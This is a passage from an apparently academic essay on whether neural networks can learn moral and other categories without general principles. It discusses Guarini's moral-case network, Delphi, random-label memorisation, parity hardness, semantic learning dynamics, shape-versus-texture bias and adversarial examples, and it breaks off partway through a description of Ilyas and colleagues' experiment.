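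Guarini therefore also looked at the hidden units. Each case's activations across the 24 units define a point in a 24-dimensional space. He used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. He drew each case as a cone whose position, size, tilt and colour showed its values on the first 14 components.

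On the first component, all the impermissible cases were on one side of zero and all the permissible cases were on the other. Within each side, killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocents generally moved a case further towards the impermissible end, while self-defence, freedom from an imposed burden and the relief of extreme suffering moved it towards the permissible end. Among the permissible cases, those with freedom from a burden or many innocent lives saved scored high on the fifth component, and those with both features scored higher still.

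The first component may separate permissible from impermissible cases only because it reflects the verdict. The output unit receives a single weighted sum of the hidden activations, so hidden activity must differ between the two kinds of case in any network that classifies them accurately. The gradual effects of particular features are better evidence, because a network could give the right verdicts without them.

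In one of Guarini's cases, Jill kills Jack to escape an imposed burden, and doing so frees her from nine months in bed and an invasion of privacy. Guarini trained the network to classify this case as impermissible, and it does. But the activity of its hidden units is closer to that for the average permissible case than to that for the average impermissible one. According to Guarini, this is because the burden outweighs the killing in the weights leading to the hidden units, while the killing outweighs the burden in the weights leading to the output.

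He argues that this counts against a very strong form of holism, on which killing-to-escape-a-burden contributes as an indivisible whole. If the parts contributed nothing of their own, it would be unclear why this case is closer to the permissible cases than killing for money or revenge is. Explaining the difference by the burden would mean accepting that a part of the case has an effect.

Human judgements of similarity seem to need a similar explanation. Suppose a man is stuck in the mouth of a cave and the people behind him will die unless he moves. In one version they must kill him to get out, in another they must wound him gravely, and in a third they need only ask him to make an effort. Killing him seems more like wounding him than like asking him to make an effort, even if all three are permissible. This makes sense if the harm still counts against the action even when the lives saved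 outweigh it.

The comparison between the network and people is loose, however, because it depends on how we measure similarity. Guarini used Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point is from the centre of a group relative to the group's spread. Suppose one group has its centre at 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and another has its centre at 10 and a standard deviation of 4. A point at 4 is closer to the first centre in a straight line (4 units rather than 6), but its Mahalanobis distance is 4 from the first group and 1.5 from the second. A case can therefore be closer to the permissible group partly because that group is more varied. Guarini accepts that another measure might give a different result, and he knew of no experiments on which measure fits people's judgements of moral cases.

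The result may also partly reflect the network's inputs. Many permissible training cases contained the phrases about a burden, bed rest and privacy, and cases that share phrases may produce similar hidden activity even before training. Tony Plate objected to Elman's word clusters for the same reason. Comparing the trained network with an untrained one would show how much of the similarity came from learning about permissibility.

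The way the network combines its inputs also makes it likely that each feature contributes separately. A phrase such as "in self-defence" adds the same amounts to the hidden units' inputs in every case, and its effect varies only because of how those units respond to the total. Together with training on partial cases, this gives the network an inductive bias towards patterns in which each feature counts either always for permissibility or always against it. Contributory standards probably describe this network well, but a different kind of network, or one trained on other labels, might need a different description.

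### Does generalisation require contributory standards?

Guarini also has an argument that would apply to any learner. If features had no usual direction, and each counted for or against an action only in the context of a particular case, a learner could not carry anything over from old cases to new ones. It would have to store every case separately, as in a table, and would have no answer for a case it had not stored.

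The odd-number category is a counterexample, because a learner can generalise even though no feature has a usual direction. Suppose a network already has the hidden layer of three threshold units from the earlier solution and learns only the weights from these units to the output. It can then learn the category from just 000, 001, 011 and 111. It will classify 010, 100, 101 and 110 correctly because the hidden units respond only to the number of features present.

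The learner in this example carries over a fact about the count. That fact is still a generality, so the example doesn't help a particularist who rejects all generalities. But it does show that a learner can generalise without knowing in which direction each feature counts. Dancy's own position is more moderate, since he allows that features have default directions, which the context can reverse. Guarini's network gives no reason to think that moral features reverse in this way, but he chose the features and labels, so it could hardly have shown that they never do.

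### Standards in the description and standards in the network

Nobody gave the network the standard "killing counts against an action", but Guarini's analysis suggests that its behaviour follows such a standard. A defender of Dancy can reply that a standard can describe a network's behaviour without being represented inside the network. Cummins made a similar point about rules that a program merely executes.

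Guarini largely accepts this. He says that the network cannot explicitly represent reasons or offer them to anyone, and that its standards are implicit in its weights. They would become explicit if another system extracted them and represented them to itself. His view resembles Horgan and Timmons's proposal that principles can belong to the standing structure of a mind. It also allows that someone who tries to state the standards behind their own quick judgements may get them wrong.

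Whether the network supports Dancy depends on what he meant. If he meant that a learner can classify moral cases without consulting a principle, his claim is about how the learner represents the pattern, and the network is a modest example. If he meant that no general standard would describe what the learner does, his claim is about the pattern itself, and the network is evidence against him because its features seem to contribute in stable directions.

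The hidden activity may still represent parts of the pattern. The context units pass it on to the next step, so the network must use it to keep track of earlier phrases. After the last phrase, though, only the output unit receives it, and that unit responds only to one weighted sum of the activity. Two cases can be far apart in the 24 dimensions and still have the same sum, so much of the similarity that Guarini measured may not affect the final verdict. He suggests that a separate reasoning system could use this information, but his network does not include one.

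Davies's test for a common mechanism would also apply to these networks. An experimenter could measure the average difference in hidden activity between matched cases of killing and allowing to die, add it to the hidden activity for new cases of allowing to die, and check whether every output moved towards impermissible.

### What the network did not have to learn

Guarini's network did not have to pick out wrong actions by their non-moral features alone, which McDowell considered the hardest part of moral learning. Its inputs include "revenge", "self-defence", "innocents" and "imposed burden", and some of these words already carry moral judgements. To recognise self-defence in real life, a person has to work out who threatened whom and whether the response was necessary, but the network was given "self-defence" as an input. Its success shows that a small network can learn to combine morally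 loaded features, but it doesn't show whether wrong actions have a pattern at the non-moral level.

Guarini also assigned the labels. If he did so by weighing a few considerations consistently, a network that learned the labels would tend to reproduce his weighing. The network is therefore a useful test of whether examples can convey such a weighing without anyone stating it, but it is not independent evidence about how morality works. Guarini calls the network "crude, simplistic, toy-like" and did not intend to settle any moral question with it.

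He also identifies a kind of learning that the network cannot do, in which learning a concept may suddenly change which cases seem alike. For example, "Jack rapes Jill" and "Huey enslaves Dewey" share no action, motive or consequence, but someone who understands autonomy can see that both actions violate it. The classifier would need new training on cases whose descriptions mention autonomy, and another system to detect when autonomy is at stake.

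People can also change a verdict when they notice that they have treated similar cases differently, as Thomson hoped her readers would. Guarini (2006), in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases*, concluded from earlier simulations that a network might manage nontrivial classification without principles, but that reclassification was more of a problem. Revising a verdict for a reason requires comparing cases and asking what justifies judging them differently. The classifier only produces a verdict for each case, so it cannot detect a conflict between verdicts.

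### Moral judgements about ordinary descriptions

Later systems were not limited to a fixed list of phrases. Delphi, a language model that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021, judged actions that users described in their own words. It had learned from the moral judgements of crowd workers in the United States rather than those of one philosopher. According to Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?*, it could answer questions that probably nobody had asked before. Delphi judged it wrong to "beat up an ocelot for toys". It is harder to explain why it called becoming a robot "bad" but becoming a cyborg "acceptable".

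Human raters accepted 92.1% of Delphi's answers, compared with 52.3% for GPT-3, a general language model from 2020 that later models have surpassed. Delphi's developers concluded that scale alone does not give a language model human values. Their comparison shows that training on moral judgements made a large difference to the answers, at least for models of that generation. It does not show whether the training created a moral category inside the network or taught it to use distinctions it had already learned from ordinary text.

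Language models learn from text in which people often call actions cruel, fair or wrong, so a model could learn which descriptions tend to occur with such words without representing what the actions have in common. It could also have internal states for harm, intention or consent and combine them in its verdict, as Guarini's network seems to combine killing and self-defence. Raters who see only the answers cannot tell which of these a model is doing. A low score does not show that GPT-3 lacked such states either, because it might have had them and failed to use them when answering.

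## Mathematical results on which categories networks can learn

One person labeled Guarini's moral cases by weighing a few considerations, so the network trained on them probably had a pattern to learn. Researchers can test what a network does without such a pattern by assigning the labels at random. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, did this with two collections of photographs. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in ten classes, such as birds, cats and trucks, and ImageNet has about 1.28 million in a thousand classes. They used the same networks and training procedure as with the original labels.

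| Images and labels | Correct on training images | Correct on new images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, true labels | 100% | 85.75% |
| CIFAR-10, random labels | 100% | 9.78% |
| ImageNet, true labels | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| ImageNet, random labels | 95.20% | 0.11% |

The networks learned nearly all the random labels, and training took only slightly longer than with the true labels. On new images they did no better than guessing, which is right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% of the time on ImageNet. No learner could have done better, because the training data contained no information about the labels of the new images. A network can therefore memorise a category that has no pattern, but it cannot predict which new cases belong to it.

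Zhang and colleagues also proved that a small network, with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights, can fit any labels for n examples with d features each. For the eight three-feature cases, their construction can use weights of 4, 2 and 1 on the features to give each case its own position on a line, from 0 for 000 to 7 for 111. Each position has a hidden unit with a threshold just below it. These units, which are called ReLUs and are common in modern networks, output 0 below their threshold and the excess above it. Only one unit responds to 000, so its output weight can be set to give the right answer there. The next unit's weight can then correct the answer for 001 without affecting 000, and so on up the line. This network has 19 weights and can produce all 256 categories, including the coin-tossed ones.

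The same network can both learn a pattern and memorise individual examples. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all the training images, and their accuracy on new images fell steadily as the share of random labels rose. The networks learned the remaining regularities and memorised the exceptions. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, discuss a mathematical account of this for simple models, in which the learned function is the sum of a smooth part that predicts well and a "spiky" part that fits individual examples.

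Even a network that has learned only random labels can develop useful internal states. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes networks that trained on random labels and then on fresh images. The earlier training sometimes helped with the later task because the networks had learned properties of the images themselves, but it could also hurt because the later layers had become too specialised. Useful internal states are therefore not enough to show that a network has found the pattern behind its labels.

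### Why generalisation needs a bias

Suppose a learner has seen seven of the eight three-feature cases, all except 111. Only two of the 256 possible categories fit what it has seen, one that includes 111 and one that does not. If it has seen only four cases, 16 categories fit, and each unseen case is in eight of them. A learner with no reason to favour some categories over others can only guess about the unseen cases. No-free-lunch theorems show more generally that no learner does well on every possible category, and that a learner does well on some because its inductive bias suits them.

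The simplest kind of bias is a limit on what the learner can represent. A single threshold unit cannot represent "an odd number present", so training never has to rule that category out. Classical learning theory measures how flexible a set of possible solutions is, and proves that if the set is inflexible enough, accuracy on the training data is a reliable guide to accuracy on new data. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that this cannot be why large networks generalise. Networks that can fit random labels are too flexible for the theorems to give a useful guarantee, yet the same networks generalise well when trained on true labels. Their bias must come mainly from training, which tends to reach some of the many solutions that fit the data rather than others.

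Many theorists describe this as a bias towards simple solutions, such as those with small weights. A linear model whose training starts with all weights at zero does reach the solution with the smallest weights, by one standard measure of overall size. But Zhang and colleagues found that this measure was a poor guide to performance. When they preprocessed images of handwritten digits, it rose from about 220 to 390, while errors on new digits fell from 1.2% to 0.6%.

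Sterkenburg and colleagues object that how simple a solution looks depends on the language used to describe it. This difficulty also came up with "an odd number of the ten present", which is short only in a vocabulary that allows counting. They also know of no theorem linking the simplicity of individual solutions to success on new data. If simple solutions do well, that needs explaining, and one explanation they consider is that people collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns for a machine to find. This seems plausible for categories such as "noun" and "game", which have survived only because each generation could learn them.

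### A short pattern that is hard to learn

Computer scientists call a category a parity if membership depends on whether an odd number of the relevant features are present. The learner must find out which features are relevant. The pattern is short, and a few examples are enough to identify it. If three of 50 features are relevant, there are 19,600 possible sets of three. Each random example rules out about half of the wrong sets, so after 20 examples there is at most a 2% chance that any wrong set still fits. If the labels contain no errors, a standard method for solving equations finds the relevant features quickly.

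Neural networks are instead usually trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes every weight a little in the direction that most reduces the error. This works well when a partly correct solution does better than a wrong one. With three features, the first feature alone gives the right answer for "at least two present" in six of the eight cases, so a network that relies on it already does better than chance. For "an odd number present", any one feature gives the right answer in only four of the eight cases, and so does the parity of any two. A network that has found two of the three features therefore scores no better than one that has found none. The same holds for larger parities when any relevant feature is missing.

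*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) shows that the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the changes to the weights, is almost the same whichever parity is the target. The differences shrink exponentially as the number of features grows, so under reasonable assumptions training needs an exponentially large number of steps. A bigger network does not help, because the difficulty is in finding the right weights, not in representing the parity.

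*Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) points out that this result does not prove that every form of gradient descent fails, and suggests that carefully chosen starting weights might let a network learn parities. The usual proofs also leave open whether a fixed parity is hard to learn, because they show only that each training method fails on some parity. For networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) proved in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* that if small random disturbances affect the training, the network learns nothing meaningful about any fixed parity above a minimum size.

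*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) rules out dead ends in training, where every small change increases the error, for the minimum-norm solutions of a model that combines features two at a time in a tree. Even when the model has half learned the parity, there is a path along which the error steadily falls, but following that path can still be very hard.

### When only a few features are relevant

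Networks can learn a parity when few features are relevant. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) tried 15 network configurations on parities with 10, 20 or 30 features, of which two, three or four were relevant. With a suitable learning rate, every configuration solved every problem within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of its runs. The number of steps grew roughly as the number of features raised to a power proportional to the number of relevant ones, which is close to the theoretical minimum for methods of this kind.

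In most runs the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell abruptly. Barak and colleagues showed that the gradient is slightly different for the relevant features from the start, and that training gradually amplifies the difference. Training was not a random search, since a random search would sometimes have succeeded early, and none of a million runs did.

Training can start to pick out the features that matter even when no single feature predicts membership. Suppose each case has five features, coded +1 if present and −1 if absent, and is a member if the first two are both present or both absent. A hidden unit starts with a weight of 1 on every feature and responds when at least three are present, which happens in 16 of the 32 possible cases. While the network's output is still close to 0, each weight changes in proportion to the average, over those 16 cases, of the feature's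 value times the correct answer (+1 for members, −1 for nonmembers). This average is 0.375 for each of the two relevant features and −0.125 for each of the others. The averages differ because the unit responds to only some of the cases. Over all 32, the average would be 0 for every feature.

The signal fades quickly as more features become relevant. With 21 features, the average for a relevant feature is about 0.18 if two are relevant but only 0.009 in size if four are. An average over N random cases has a sampling error of about 1/√N, so the error shrinks to the size of the signal after about 32 cases when two features are relevant and about 11,600 when four are. A network therefore needs far more cases to make progress towards the four-feature rule, even though that rule takes hardly any more words to state.

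These experiments also show that a network can perform at chance while its weights are steadily improving. Someone who looked only at its answers would wrongly conclude that it had learned nothing.

### The semantic network

Most everyday categories are easier to learn than parity because their features tend to occur together. For example, animals with wings usually have feathers. David Rumelhart designed a network to learn facts about plants and animals, and Timothy Rogers and James McClelland later studied it at length. The network receives an item and a relation, such as "canary" and "can", and has to produce the right properties, such as "grow", "move" and "fly". Each item has its own input unit, so the input for a canary is no more similar to the input for a robin than to the input for an oak.

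As the network learns, its hidden activity first separates animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally individual items from each other. Children also tend to learn broad distinctions before fine ones. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, derived this order from a simpler network that maps each item to its properties through one hidden layer of linear units, which output the weighted sum of their inputs unchanged.

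One of their examples has four items and seven properties:

| Property | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This table contains the correlations between the inputs and the outputs, up to a constant factor. Singular value decomposition splits it into a sum of simpler tables, called modes. Each mode has an overall strength, s, and a score for every item and every property. In the animal–plant mode, the canary and the salmon score ½ and the oak and the rose score −½.

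Multiplying each row of the table by the item scores and adding the products gives 0 for growing, 1 for moving, −1 for roots, ½ each for flying and swimming, and −½ each for bark and petals. The squares of these numbers add up to 3, so the strength of the animal–plant mode is √3, or about 1.73. A mode on which all four items have the same score has strength √7, or about 2.65. The canary–salmon mode, which gives the two plants a score of 0, has strength 1, and so does the oak–rose mode. The animal–plant mode is stronger than these two because it involves more items and more properties.

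### How fast each mode grows

Two layers of weights have to carry each mode. Let c be its strength in the weights from the items to the hidden units, and d its strength in the weights from the hidden units to the properties. The network as a whole then expresses the mode with strength a = cd, and learning is complete when a reaches s. A change in c affects the output only through d, and the other way round, so gradient descent changes them at these rates:

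τ dc/dt = d(s − cd)

τ dd/dt = c(s − cd)

Here t is time and τ is a constant that sets the speed of learning. If c and d start out small and equal, they stay equal, and the rate of change of their product is

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Growth is slow at first because a is small. It is fastest when a is half of s, and it stops when a reaches s. Early on, a grows roughly as e^(2st/τ), so a small advantage in strength soon becomes a large lead. If a starts at a₀, it reaches half of s after about (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀).

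A network without a hidden layer has only one set of weights, and the strength b of each mode follows τ db/dt = s − b. Every mode therefore takes the same time to get halfway to its final value s, however large s is. The next table compares the two networks, with a₀ = 0.0001 and b starting at 0.

| Mode | Strength | Half learned, with hidden layer | Half learned, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by all four | 2.65 | 1.9τ | 0.7τ |
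| Animal–plant | 1.73 | 2.8τ | 0.7τ |
| Canary–salmon | 1 | 4.6τ | 0.7τ |
| Oak–rose | 1 | 4.6τ | 0.7τ |

At 3.5τ, the network with a hidden layer has learned 91% of the animal–plant mode but only 10% of the modes that separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose. The hidden layer changes the order in which a linear network learns, but it doesn't let the network compute anything new, because a single layer of weights can compute anything that two can.

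The theory also predicts particular mistakes along the way. Each prediction is the sum of what the modes contribute to it, where 1 means that the item has the property and 0 that it doesn't:

| Modes learned so far | Canary moves | Oak moves | Canary flies | Salmon flies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Shared and animal–plant | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

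Partway through training, the network gets better at predicting which things move but worse at predicting whether salmon fly, although no training example linked salmon with flying. Saxe and colleagues compare this with young children who believe that worms have bones. The network without a hidden layer never makes this kind of temporary error.

### The same answers with and without an internal state

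After training, both networks give the same answers about the four items. In the network with a hidden layer, the hidden activity differs between animals and plants, and the output weights use this difference to predict which items move and which have roots. This activity qualifies as an explicit representation of the distinction, even though nobody gave the network the word "animal". The representation is distributed across units in ways that vary between networks.

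The other network connects each item directly to each property through a weight, with no activity in between. A mathematician can find the animal–plant mode in those weights, but the distinction is only implicit in them.

The two networks differ in how they extend a new fact to other items. Suppose each learns that canaries have a new property by changing only the weights that lead to a new output unit. In the network with a hidden layer, the new unit's output is 1 for the canary, 0.37 for the salmon and 0.14 for the oak, because the other items' hidden activity overlaps with the canary's to different degrees. Earlier in training, when the network has learned only the shared and animal–plant modes, the output is 1 for the salmon and 0.21 for the oak. Saxe and colleagues point out that children, too, extend new facts to fewer things as they grow older. In the network without a hidden layer,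 only the canary's weight changes, so the output is 0 for both the salmon and the oak.

### Categories whose members share no feature

Saxe and colleagues show that networks learn broad distinctions first in a large class of family trees, not just in the four-item example. In their model of evolution, each feature passes down a branching tree and has a small chance of changing at every branch. The modes then correspond to the branches, and those for the broadest groups are the strongest. The order can be different with other kinds of data. If the groups at some lower level differ systematically from each other, the modes for that level can be the strongest, and the network learns them first.

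They also calculated when a network can find a category hidden among many irrelevant items and features. Suppose there are 1,000 items and 1,600 features, and a category consists of 40 items and 40 characteristic features. Each member has a 60% chance of having each characteristic feature. For every other pairing of an item and a feature, the chance is 20%. Almost certainly, no feature is shared by all 40 members. The network is never given category labels and only learns to predict which features each item has.

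Whether it finds the category depends on a quantity that Saxe and colleagues call coherence:

C = (p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) × KₒK_f / √(NₒN_f)

Here p and q are the two probabilities, Kₒ and K_f are the numbers of items and features in the category, and Nₒ and N_f are the total numbers. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.2, the first factor is 1, so C is 1,600/1,265, or about 1.26. The network learns a category only if C is above 1, and learns it more accurately the higher C is, so it can learn this one, though imperfectly. A category of 30 items and 30 features with the same probabilities has a C of about 0.71, so the network does not learn it, even though its members resemble each other in the same way.

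### How far the theory applies

The equations hold only if the units are linear, learning is gradual, and the weights start small and roughly balanced between the two layers. A network that has already learned a good deal before training begins can learn in a very different order. The inputs must also be uncorrelated, as they are when each item has its own input unit. Photographs of canaries and robins don't meet this condition, because they are alike before any learning.

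Linearity is the most serious restriction. In the three-feature categories, the inputs are the features and the output is membership, all coded as +1 or −1. Each feature has a correlation of 0.5 with "at least two present", which gives a linear network one mode to learn, with strength 0.87. Each feature has a correlation of 0 with "an odd number present", so that category has no mode and a linear network never begins to learn it.

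Networks with nonlinear units often learn in stages too, with long plateaus and sudden improvements. But according to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), mathematicians have proved this only for linear networks and for two-layer networks with particular kinds of data. Proving it for deeper networks over the whole of training remains an open problem.

Whether a network learns broad categories before fine ones also depends on the training method, not only on the data. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares ordinary gradient descent with spectral gradient descent, a simplified version of the newer Muon method. In two-layer linear networks, ordinary gradient descent learns the modes one after another, while the spectral method learns them all at once.

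Experiments suggest that larger networks have a similar bias towards simple regularities. *Position* (2026) reviews findings that networks first learn how the averages of the classes differ, then how pairs of features vary together, and only later more complicated combinations. This is consistent with the difficulty of parity, because when three or more features are relevant and all cases are equally likely, members and non-members have the same averages and the same pairwise correlations. The review also cautions that networks may favour frequent patterns rather than simple ones, and that in nature the frequent patterns may happen to be simple.

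A bias of this kind can lead a network to a proxy pattern. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, compare learning to finding the shortest message that describes both a rule and whatever the rule leaves unexplained. Suppose a proxy takes 10 bits to describe and leaves half a bit unexplained per example, while the pattern the category depends on takes 100 bits and leaves a tenth of a bit. The proxy gives the shorter message until there are 225 examples, after which the other pattern does. On a partly artificial test, Marty and colleagues found that networks changed the features they relied on in the order this account predicts. More data does not always help, because with enough examples a complicated but unreliable cue can also shorten the message.

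### What follows for the argument from competence

The Canberrans argued that if people can apply a category to new cases, its members must have something in common. The mathematics partly supports this. A learner that reliably does better than chance on new cases must be using some regularity that connects them with the old ones, and there is no such regularity when a category's members are chosen by coin toss.

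But the regularity need not be a feature that all members share, as the category of 40 items shows, and people need not be able to state it. In that example, the network learns a long list of item scores and feature scores, each depending on the others. The Canberrans could accept this, but a defender of shapelessness could deny that a statistical tendency is a "real similarity".

These results count against using learnability to test whether a category has a pattern. The pattern in parity over many features can be stated in one sentence, yet ordinary training fails to find it, while a method for solving equations succeeds. So if McDowell's outsider failed to predict our moral verdicts, that failure alone would not show whether wrong actions are shapeless or the outsider has the wrong inductive bias.

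Classical learning theory assumes that new cases come from the same source as the training examples, as they did in the tests with photographs. A learner can do well on such cases by using a proxy pattern. Its success does not guarantee the right answer about cases that nobody has met, which philosophers tend to ask about, such as waking up connected to a famous violinist.

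## Tests of trained networks on altered inputs

Researchers can test whether a network relies on a proxy pattern by building inputs that its training data left out, for which the proxy and the intended pattern lead to different answers. They then check which answer the network gives.

The proxy "first feature present" differs from "at least two present" only on inputs 011 and 100, so only those two inputs can tell them apart. A unit that accepts 100 and rejects 011 follows the first feature, while one that accepts 011 and rejects 100 follows the category.

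A threshold unit trained on the other six cases does neither. Updates on 110 and 101 bring its weights to 2, 1 and 1. It then sorts all six training cases correctly, so learning stops. Its total is 2 for both 100 and 011, above the threshold of 1.5, so it accepts both. It has learned "the first feature, or both of the others". An experimenter who tested only 100 would have wrongly concluded that the unit follows the first feature alone. Tests of this kind compare the patterns the experimenter has thought of, and the network may follow a different one.

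### Shape against texture

A photograph of a cat shows both its shape and its fur, so a network could learn to recognise cats by either. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, separated the two cues with style transfer, which redraws one image with the surface patterns of another. One of their pictures has the outline of a tabby cat and the skin of an elephant.

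The test used 160 pictures of objects from 16 categories, such as cat, car and bottle, and 48 pictures of textures. Four networks trained on ImageNet had each classified all of these pictures correctly. Combining the objects with the textures produced 1,280 new pictures, most of which had the shape of one category and the texture of another. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions did not mention shape or texture, and said that there was no right or wrong answer.

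The table covers only answers that matched one of the two cues. A substantial share matched neither.

| | Followed shape | Followed texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

Geirhos and colleagues also tested the networks on silhouettes and line drawings, which have little or no texture. The networks did much worse than people, but they had trained on photographs and may have failed simply because these images were unfamiliar. The mixed pictures reduce this problem because they look more like photographs.

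Other results suggest that the networks may have learned texture because it is often enough to identify the category. A network that can only examine patches of 9 by 9 pixels cannot recognise the outline of an animal, yet its top five answers included the right one for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues then gave every training image the texture of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the category. The patch network's top-five accuracy on these images was only 10.0%. A ResNet-50 trained on them followed shape in 81% of its decisions on the mixed pictures, up from 22%. The same design can therefore learn to follow texture or shape, depending on the training data.

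Shape, like texture, is a proxy for whatever makes something a cat, since a cat-shaped cushion is not a cat. Calling only texture the proxy assumes that the category depends on shape. A cat with elephant skin has no correct label in this experiment, so the result shows only which cue the network follows when the two conflict.

### Whether the networks relied on texture

A cue can prevail in a conflict because it is more conspicuous, even if a network seldom needs it for ordinary photographs. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, also found three flaws in the mixed pictures:

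- The textures included colours and pieces of outline, so a network that followed "texture" may have been following those.
- The texture covered the background as well as the object, which gave it more of the picture than the shape had.
- The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape.

The second flaw seems to matter a lot. According to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), removing the texture from the background raised the shape scores of ordinary networks about as much as retraining on painted images did.

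Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time, rather than putting cues in conflict, and measured how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3 by 3 grid destroys the overall outline, and a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up local shapes, such as an eye or a wheel. To reduce texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but largely preserves edges. The twenty human participants chose from written category names instead of icons.

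| Accuracy kept | Texture reduced | Outline disrupted | Local shape disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% |
| CLIP | 95% | 96% | 76% |

CLIP is a network that learned to match images with their captions. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the older networks depended mainly on local shape and that better training reduces this dependence. If they are right, these networks resemble the threshold unit that accepted both 100 and 011, because the explanation that fits them is not one of the two that the original test allowed for.

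However, the comparison between texture and shape is uneven. Burgert and colleagues measured both effects and found that the filter left about half of the texture, while the finer shuffling left only about a fifth of the shape. ResNet-50 might have lost more accuracy if the filter had removed more texture, but stronger filters would not settle this because they also removed more of the shape.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, add that many of the mixed pictures are hard to recognise. When people named the textures, their agreement was only 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.73 for the shapes. When networks could choose from all thousand ImageNet labels, they named the shape's category 4% of the time on average and the texture's 21%. The usual score doesn't show this because it is a ratio. A network that gets 8% of shapes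 and 2% of textures right has the same score as one that gets 80% and 20%.

Kim and colleagues built a replacement for the older test of shape and texture preference, using 6,000 images that each isolate one cue. ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.77 on the old test and 0.49 on the new one, where 0.5 means no preference. But the new test takes its shapes from categories such as clocks and its textures from categories such as strawberries, so the two cues never conflict. It measures how well a network recognises each cue alone, not which cue would determine its classification if they conflicted.

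### Newer vision and vision-language models

Recent results on shape and texture vary with how the network was trained. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard vision networks still mostly followed texture on a small set of images whose shape and texture conflicted, and that adding language to their training shifted them towards shape. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026), generative models leaned much more towards shape than traditional convolutional networks, though the results varied widely between kinds of object. On Kim and colleagues' new test, two families of large networks, OpenCLIP (trained on captioned images) and DINOv2, preferred shape. On the older mixed pictures, two of the three OpenCLIP networks showed no significant preference.

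Vision-language models combine an image network with a language model, so people can ask them questions about a picture. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) tested many such models on the original mixed pictures, including GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which newer models have since replaced. When the models chose from a list of categories, they followed shape in 52.9% to 73.8% of decisions, far more than ResNet-50 but well short of people. CLIP, which supplied the image network for many of these models, followed shape about 60% of the time.

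Gavrikov and colleagues also found that changing the prompt could raise one model's share of shape decisions from 49% to 72%, with little effect on accuracy. The image network receives only the picture, so its activity was the same whatever the prompt. If the answer for a picture switched between texture and shape, that activity must have carried information about both. Yet in the models whose answer probabilities they could inspect, nearly all the probability went to one option, and the second most likely option was usually not the one that matched the other cue. An answer that follows texture is therefore poor evidence that a network doesn't represent shape.

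### Predictive features that people do not notice

People can see both shape and texture, but networks also respond to features that people do not notice. Adversarial examples demonstrate this. They are images with alterations that change a network's answer but are too small for people to see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the alterations often change features that do predict the category, whereas many researchers had regarded adversarial examples as flaws in the networks.

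"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that assigns a number to an input x. For two categories labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above 0. A useful feature is non-robust if a small, deliberately chosen change δ to each input can make the average of y·f(x + δ) negative.

Suppose images have 10,000 pixels, and each pixel is on average 0.03 units brighter than normal in pictures of cats and 0.03 units darker in pictures of dogs. Individual pixels vary independently by about 1 unit, so nobody could see the difference in any one of them. But the average over all pixels varies by only 1/√10,000 = 0.01 units, so whether it is above or below normal identifies the animal 99.9% of the time. Darkening every pixel in cat pictures by 0.06 units, and brightening every pixel in dog pictures by the same amount, makes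 the average indicate the wrong animal 99.9% of the time.

To find out whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets that look mislabelled:

1. They took a photograph, of a dog for example, and chose another category as the target, such as cat.
2. They altered the photograph very slightly until an ordinary trained network classified it as a cat.
3. They labelled the altered photograph "cat", although people would still see a dog.
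4. They trained a new network on many such images and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

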